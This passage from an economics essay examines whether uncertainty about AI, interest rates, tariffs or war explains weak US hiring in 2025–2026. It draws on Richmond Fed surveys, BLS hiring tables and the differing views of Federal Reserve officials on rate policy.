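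Interest rates fit the timing of the slowdown much better. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, the month job openings peaked. Higher rates should reduce hiring most in construction, real estate and factories that make durable goods such as cars and machinery, because their customers often borrow.

By 2026 this pattern was hard to find. Construction companies hired 366,000 people in July 2026, up from 333,000 a year earlier. Makers of durable goods also hired slightly more, while real estate companies hired somewhat fewer. Data center construction may again be offsetting weakness in ordinary building work, so these figures do not show that interest rates had stopped affecting hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggested that employers were slowing down because of high interest rates and inflation. That is possible, but the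 fall in payrolls is not enough to establish the cause.

### What employers told the Richmond Fed

For *What Businesses Are Saying* (2026), Richmond Fed staff talked to employers between early February and mid-March, mostly before the war began. The Richmond Fed serves Maryland, Virginia, the Carolinas, Washington, D.C., and most of West Virginia. Few companies said they had cut staff because of AI. But AI was a bigger threat to new hires than to existing employees, and hopes for what it could soon do "seemed to have helped many firms slow down hiring".

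This is some of the best support for Schmid's claim because it comes from a different region and almost the same weeks. "Many firms" is also stronger than his "some businesses". But the motive differs a little from the one Schmid described, since these employers hoped AI would do more of the work.

The Richmond Fed also reported that most companies said they would hire more freely if government policy were less volatile and growth were much stronger, but they expected neither. If they predicted their own behavior correctly, many would have started hiring again under those conditions without knowing anything more about AI. So AI may have made it easier to put off hiring, while policy and weak growth were the main reasons for doing so.

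Most of the companies were keeping their headcount flat or letting it shrink as people left. But so few people were leaving that this had become a slow way to cut costs, and a few companies around Washington and in West Virginia thought they might have to lay people off. Some companies had found that AI worked best alongside employees who knew the business well, which gave them a reason to keep their existing staff. AI could therefore contribute to both low hiring and low firing.

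Some manufacturers wanted to hire but preferred temporary workers to full-time ones. They may have been waiting for more information, though probably not about AI, since these were factories in the middle of a tariff dispute.

### Why it is hard to say how much is due to AI

When several kinds of uncertainty arrive together, there may be no single correct answer to how much each one contributed to a hiring pause. Suppose the hypothetical company considering an analyst loses $15,000 if it waits a year, and $40,000 if it hires someone it then has to let go. There is a 25 percent chance that AI makes the job unnecessary and a 25 percent chance that the war does, by ruining sales. For simplicity, assume at most one of these can happen.

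Each risk has an expected cost of $10,000, and the company would still hire if it faced only one of them. Together they have an expected cost of $20,000, so it waits. Removing either the risk from AI or the risk from the war would end the pause. By that test, each is responsible for the whole pause, and their shares add up to 200 percent.

If each chance were 40 percent, either risk alone would cost $16,000, enough to make the company wait. The company would still wait if just one were removed, so by the same test, neither would be responsible. An executive who has to name one main reason on a survey form could honestly choose either.

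Researchers can still compare industries. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have weakened most in industries that do a lot of office work. The table uses July 2026 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| People hired (thousands) | July 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 70 | 73 | 68 |
| Financial activities | 214 | 181 | 149 |
| Professional and business services | 1,047 | 1,088 | 900 |
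| All three | 1,331 | 1,342 | 1,117 |
| All other employers | 3,894 | 3,990 | 3,937 |

Between July 2025 and July 2026, hiring fell by 16 percent in the three office industries and rose by 1 percent everywhere else. But in June 2026, the three industries together were hiring slightly more people than a year earlier. A drop that appears in a single month is more likely to be noise or a short-lived dip than an effect of AI. Financial activities was the only one of the three industries where hiring was clearly down in both months, and finance also depends heavily on interest rates.

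Reyes's study of newspaper coverage comes closest to finding that AI uncertainty is partly to blame, but it measured employment, not hiring, and its data end just as the tariffs arrived and long before the war. Fed governor Michael Barr said in September 2026 that AI had not yet had a material impact on the labor market, according to Campbell (2026), in *Barr*. He was judging the economy as a whole, so some employers could still be pausing hiring.

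### Is office hiring coming back?

Some of the jobs where an AI pause would be most likely showed signs of recovery in the fall of 2026. Irwin reported that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Professional and business services also added 70,000 jobs that month, according to the first estimate, for a gain of 269,000 since October 2025. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if companies had been waiting to find out which skills they needed and were now starting to hire again.

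It is too early to be confident that hiring has recovered, because job openings don't always lead to hires, and the national hires rate did not rise in October. Temporary help agencies accounted for about 19,000 of the 70,000 new jobs, so some employers still seemed reluctant to hire permanent staff. The information industry, where AI is widely used, lost 33,000 jobs from August to October.

Finding work also had not become much easier for the long-term unemployed. In October, about 2.0 million people had been unemployed for at least 27 weeks, slightly more than in February, although total unemployment had fallen. The number of unemployed people looking for a first job fell only slightly over the same period, from 805,000 to 778,000.

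Economists disagreed about the November report, in which payrolls fell by 6,000 and unemployment dropped to 4.0 percent. Rainey reported that Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted to work already had jobs. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw an economy with "little hiring and little dynamism". They disagree partly about what counts as strength, since a labor market can have low unemployment and still be very hard to enter.

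By Waller's test, weak wage growth favors Long's interpretation. Wages had risen 3 percent over the year, less than inflation of 3.7 percent. The labor force had also shrunk by about a million in a year, according to Rainey, although each January's new population estimates may account for some of that. Unemployment was therefore falling partly because fewer people were looking for work.

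## Would lower interest rates restart hiring?

Lower interest rates would probably lead some hesitant companies to hire by increasing sales, which makes it more expensive to leave a job empty. But by the fall of 2026 Americans were already spending freely and inflation was well above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, so a cut would have raised hiring only slightly while adding to inflation. Schmid's opposition to cuts looked sound by then, though inflation was a better reason for it than the structural causes of weak hiring. Some officials agreed with him that AI was holding back hiring but still wanted lower rates, mainly because they interpreted inflation differently.

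### Schmid's case against cuts

The FOMC lowered its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September, October and December 2025. Schmid voted for the first cut and against the other two. He explained his dissents in his January 2026 speech in Kansas City.

Rate cuts create jobs by getting households and companies to spend more. But Schmid thought hiring was weak mainly for structural reasons, not because of too little spending. If he was right, companies that could not or would not hire many more workers would mostly respond to extra spending by raising prices. He concluded that more cuts would not "do much to patch over any cracks in the labor market". He feared they would have a longer-lasting effect on inflation, because people would start to doubt that the Fed was serious about its target.

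His other two reasons do not depend on why hiring was weak. First, inflation was about 3 percent and had been above the target for more than four years. Second, he thought interest rates were no longer holding the economy back much. He inferred that the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, had risen, though nobody can observe it directly. The government was paying about 4.2 percent to borrow for ten years, compared with an average of 2.4 percent in the 2010s, yet Americans were investing more of the national income than they had then and saving less. If people invest more even though borrowing costs more, a given interest rate restrains them less than it used to.

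Near the end of the speech, Schmid said that some cooling of the labor market was probably necessary to keep the inflation outlook from getting worse. This fits poorly with the structural argument, because if high interest rates can cool the labor market, lower ones should be able to warm it. His position makes more sense as a claim that rate cuts would create few jobs relative to the inflation they caused than as a claim that they would create no jobs.

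### Can a rate cut persuade a waiting company to hire?

A rate cut doesn't make a company less unsure about AI, but it can increase the profit the company gives up by waiting. The hypothetical company that postponed hiring an analyst would have hired at once if the analyst's first-year surplus had been a little over $20,000 instead of $15,000. Stronger sales after a rate cut could make up the difference, even if the company remained just as unsure about AI. So interest rates still have some effect on a hiring pause even if its cause is structural.

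That power comes almost entirely from customers, since the company's own borrowing costs hardly matter. If the interest rate it uses to value next year's money falls from 4 to 3 percent, the advantage of waiting shrinks by less than $100, from about $5,385 to $5,291.

Sales would have to rise a good deal, though. If the analyst costs $85,000 a year and brings in $100,000, the company needs the analyst to bring in 5 percent more before it will hire. A quarter-point cut is unlikely to do that, but it could be enough for a company already within a few hundred dollars of hiring. As in Bloom's model, uncertainty also makes companies slower to respond, so many may still not hire after a small rise in sales.

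The effect of extra spending also depends on why a job is empty.

| Why the job is empty | Effect of extra spending on hiring | Effect of extra spending on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sales are low | Company hires | Small, as long as suitable people are out of work |
| Company is waiting to learn about AI | Companies close to hiring go ahead | Larger, because the rest have too few staff to meet the new orders |
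| AI does the work | Little for that job, but perhaps more jobs elsewhere | Small, if AI can handle the extra orders cheaply |
| Company cannot find applicants | Little | Large, because employers bid up wages |

Schmid's argument works best for the last row, the retirements he mentioned in March. It is weaker for AI. A company that is waiting has some reason to respond to higher sales, and if AI is doing more of the work, the economy can produce more before prices start to rise.

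### Was spending too low?

If hiring was weak because customers were spending too little, Schmid's argument about jobs fails at its second step. There was some evidence for that explanation in 2025, when firms in Oklahoma named low expected sales as the main restraint on hiring more often than any structural reason. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in an April 2026 speech in Detroit, republished by the Bank for International Settlements, that demand for workers nationally had fallen more than supply in 2025, and that firms were reluctant to hire partly because they were unsure about the economic outlook.

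Schmid called overall inflation the best indicator of the balance between supply and demand in the economy. Companies struggle to raise prices when customers are scarce, so inflation of 3 percent meant that demand was growing faster than supply. The economy had also grown at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

But prices can also rise because costs do. In February, *Labor Market Data* (Waller 2026) estimated that inflation would have been close to 2 percent without the tariffs. If a tariff adds $100 to the price of a washing machine, a family that buys one has $100 less to spend at restaurants, so the tariff raises inflation and reduces demand for waiters. Inflation of 3 percent at the start of 2026 was therefore only moderate evidence that spending was strong.

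The evidence was better by the summer. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in May, examined the prices of 199 kinds of goods and services for *In Our Time*, his speech at the Kansas City Fed's annual August conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Warsh (2026) reported that 54 percent of what consumers buy had gone up by more than 3 percent in a year, compared with a usual share of 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic. Tariffs and expensive oil raise some prices far more than others, at least at first, so such widespread increases point toward strong demand. Consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, had also grown by more than 2 percent over the year, and business investment in equipment and intangibles such as software had grown by about 9 percent.

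Some employers can be short of customers even when overall spending is strong. Waller noted in February that most of the previous year's business investment had gone into data centers and related projects. Data centers use a lot of electricity and expensive equipment but need few workers. Retailers were also telling him that richer shoppers were still spending while lower- and middle-income shoppers had begun to cut back. AI investment and spending by wealthy households could therefore keep inflation high while a discount store in Omaha had too few customers to justify another cashier. A rate cut would help the store, but it would also encourage the spending that was already pushing up prices.

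The three rate cuts of 2025 partly tested Schmid's prediction. Job growth picked up in 2026 and unemployment fell, but the hires rate barely rose. Inflation went from around 3 percent to 3.6 percent in September, the figure Schmid cited in Hawaii, according to EconoTimes. These results are fairly close to what he had warned of, although job growth improved more than he might have expected. But the war with Iran and the construction of data centers also raised prices in 2026, and nobody knows how many people companies would have hired if the FOMC had left rates alone.

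### Officials who agreed about AI and disagreed about rates

Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, came closest to Schmid's reasoning. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026), she said on 24 February that if AI raised productivity, unemployment could rise while the economy kept growing strongly. That rise might not mean more slack, economists' word for idle workers and equipment that extra spending could put to use without raising inflation. The Fed might then be unable to lower unemployment without adding to inflation. Cook was discussing a possibility. At the time, unemployment was 4.3 percent and layoffs were low, though she saw signs that the change had begun among coders and recent graduates.

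Her fellow governor Michael Barr had made a similar argument a week earlier in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). He said that monetary policy cannot fix structural causes of unemployment, but that policymakers may struggle to tell at the time whether a change is structural or cyclical. Some parts of the labor market could be changing structurally while others are not. This is a problem for Schmid and anyone else who wants to base interest rates on the distinction. If the Fed treats a shortage of customers as structural, people stay out of work needlessly, while the opposite mistake causes inflation.

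Campbell reported that by late September Barr still saw no material effect of AI on the labor market. If Barr was right, AI can't have been the reason that rate cuts would fail to restart hiring, and Schmid would have had to base his structural argument on aging and immigration.

Waller accepted much of what Schmid said about AI but wanted lower rates. Newsquawk's *Fed Governor Waller says there are reasons including AI* reports that he listed AI among the reasons hiring might stay weak, and said chief executives were telling him it would lead to significant job cuts. In January, when the committee held rates steady, he voted for another cut. He saw a real risk of a serious downturn in the labor market and little risk of higher inflation. In February he called the choice between a cut and a hold in March "close to a coin flip", and said another weak jobs report would favor a cut.

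Stephen Miran, also a governor, reached the opposite conclusion from Schmid. In early March he said the Fed should respond to the "AI job transition" with easier policy, according to notes published by Newsquawk. After the 6 March jobs report he told CNBC that "we don't have an inflation problem", as MortgagePoint's *Job Losses in February Bolster the Case for More Interest Rate Cuts* reported. He also argued that supply was growing faster than demand, which would let the economy expand without more inflation, according to Trading Economics' *Tight Monetary Policy Risks Growth*.

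Miran's view is reasonable. If AI lets 97 people do the work of 100, three lose their jobs only if customers keep buying the same amount. If customers buy about 3 percent more, all 100 have work, and companies don't need to raise prices because they are producing more. A central bank could therefore respond to a structural change by encouraging people to spend. This would work only if the three people could do the new work and spending would grow too slowly without the Fed's help.

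This logic applies to companies that have replaced workers with AI, not to those that have paused hiring, as Schmid described. A company that is still deciding what to do gets no extra output from AI, so it gives the Fed no new room to cut rates. The people it did not hire are idle, as in an ordinary slump, but the company is slower to hire them when sales improve.

| Official | AI and jobs | Inflation | Preferred policy in early 2026 |
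|---|---|---|---|
| Schmid | Firms weigh new staff against AI | A sign that demand is outrunning supply | No more cuts |
| Barr | May be hurting some young workers | Significant risk that it stays too high | Hold for some time |
| Waller | One reason hiring may stay weak | Close to 2 percent without tariffs | Cut in January, undecided about March |
| Miran | A transition the Fed should ease | Not a problem | Cut in March |

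Their preferred policies match their views on inflation much more closely than their views on AI. Miran, for example, soon changed his mind about interest rates without needing new information about AI. On 25 March he said he had raised his projection for rates at the end of the year by half a percentage point, "not due to oil and Iran, but due to the inflation data", according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Miran Says He Raised Rate Projection Due to Inflation Data* (2026).

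By the fall, Fed officials were talking about AI more as a source of growth and inflation. Cook expected productivity gains to slow inflation modestly within a few years (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). But she worried about how long that would take, and named price pressure from building AI infrastructure as one of her main concerns for 2027 (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*).

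In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*, delivered in November, Daly (2026) described a technology-driven boom in growth. She showed that productivity growth, averaged over ten years, was not yet close to what electrification had achieved. She said that everyone expected AI to be transformative but nobody knew exactly when, and that people who set interest rates had to look at what was happening now. The next day, Jefferson (2026) gave a speech on productivity, *New technology, old questions*.

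### Warsh's argument for lower rates

Before these debates turned to inflation, Warsh had offered a more hopeful reason to cut rates. He argued that AI could make the economy much more efficient, allowing it to grow faster without more inflation and potentially letting the Fed lower rates, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). Unlike Miran's concern for people changing jobs, Warsh's argument would hold even if AI put nobody out of work.

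The main difficulty is that AI may raise demand before it raises production. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and services a year and demand is also 100. Companies start building data centers, which raises demand to 101 in the first year, but AI does not raise production to 101 until the third. In the meantime, buyers compete for too few goods and prices rise. If the Fed cuts rates in the first year because it expects production to grow, it widens the gap between demand and production.

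Even after the gains arrive, interest rates might need to be higher than before. Barr said companies would want more capital to use the technology, while households expecting higher wages would save less. Both changes push up the neutral rate, so he thought the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Cook agreed that AI investment might have raised the neutral rate for now, but thought this could reverse once the productivity gains arrived, or if a larger share of income went to the well-off. In August, the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concluded that data center investment was pushing rates up, though weak housing investment was offsetting it. It found no clear sign yet that AI was slowing inflation.

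As chair, Warsh has been careful about acting on his argument. In July he told Congress there would be "more labor" and higher wages if AI followed the pattern of earlier technologies, FedScoop reported. At Jackson Hole he left open whether AI would complement workers or compete with them, and when it would raise productivity. He had set up a task force on productivity and jobs, but said its recommendations would have "no bearing on decisions we make in the current policy conjuncture".

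He also attributed low turnover partly to the large number of people who changed jobs after the pandemic, which he said had left workers and employers better matched. He considered the labor market consistent with full employment. On that view, a rate cut would do little to restart hiring.

The task force held a conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November. Rugaber reported that Warsh still thought AI could lift growth substantially above its long-run average, but that he spent more time on the dangers than in previous speeches. Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues were blaming data centers for faster price increases. One danger he described was that AI investments might earn less than people hoped, which could lower stock prices, slow the economy and raise unemployment.

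In that scenario, AI would cause cyclical weakness. Companies would stop hiring because customers and investors had less to spend. Lower interest rates would then be a suitable remedy, which is the opposite of the policy Schmid recommended for an AI-related hiring pause.

### What the FOMC did in 2026

The committee kept its main interest rate between 3.5 and 3.75 percent from January to July. In March, policymakers still expected to cut it later in the year. They held it again in June, at Warsh's first meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). Warsh said policymakers all agreed in July that inflation was too high, and that "a good majority" preferred to wait for more information before deciding on a change.

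Federal Reserve policymakers voted 12 to 0 on 16 September to raise the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point (Federal Reserve, 2026). In October they left it at 3.75 to 4 percent, but two of the 12 voters wanted another increase, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026). After the next inflation figures, many policymakers signaled that they would support further increases, possibly in December, Rugaber reported. Schmid had no vote at these meetings, but he had called for tighter policy in August.

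In its October statement, the committee cited strong productivity growth and robust investment without naming AI (Dow Jones, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026). It said job gains "have kept pace with the workforce". This is close to Schmid's point about population, since it compares job growth with the number of available workers instead of with the larger gains of earlier years.

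In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) told reporters that day that the committee had focused mainly on prices because inflation had been above its target for close to six years. He called conditions for employment "quite positive". He added that members had discussed fast-moving changes in technology, and that high-tech investment was leading the growth in capital spending. AI therefore probably influenced the decisions through companies' spending on it rather than through a pause in hiring. The FOMC ended up near Schmid's preferred policy, but inflation was sufficient reason for it to do so.

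### Training and other remedies

Officials who think interest rates are the wrong tool mostly point to other parts of government. Cook suggested that education and workforce policy could address unemployment caused by AI in a more targeted way. Barr called for investment in training, creating jobs and connecting workers with them. In his most extreme scenario, in which AI leaves a large share of people unable to get work, he thought society would also have to rethink the safety net. He wanted these discussions to begin while companies were still early in adopting AI, because people who start their careers in a weak job market can earn less for years.

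Barr also admitted that the record of past efforts to help workers through such changes "is not encouraging". Training is also hard to plan during a hiring pause if employers are still working out which skills they need. A college can't know what to teach, and a student who begins a two-year course may finish it after those needs have changed. Training should be more useful once companies have redefined their jobs, as some employers in the Tenth District seemed to have done by November.

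Waller was less inclined to intervene. He said policymakers "must let the disruption occur" and trust that the long-run benefits will exceed the short-run costs, according to American Banker's *Waller*. That may be good advice about whether to slow down AI, but it offers little to a graduate who can't find a first job, since the people harmed in the short run may not be the ones who benefit later.

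A temporary payment to employers who hire would address a hiring pause more directly than training or a rate cut. The hypothetical company that put off hiring an analyst would hire now for a little over $5,000 if the offer expired within the year. If the payment were permanent, the company could wait and still have a 50% chance of collecting it, so the payment would have to exceed $10,000 to get the company to hire now. The government would also pay many employers who were going to hire anyway.
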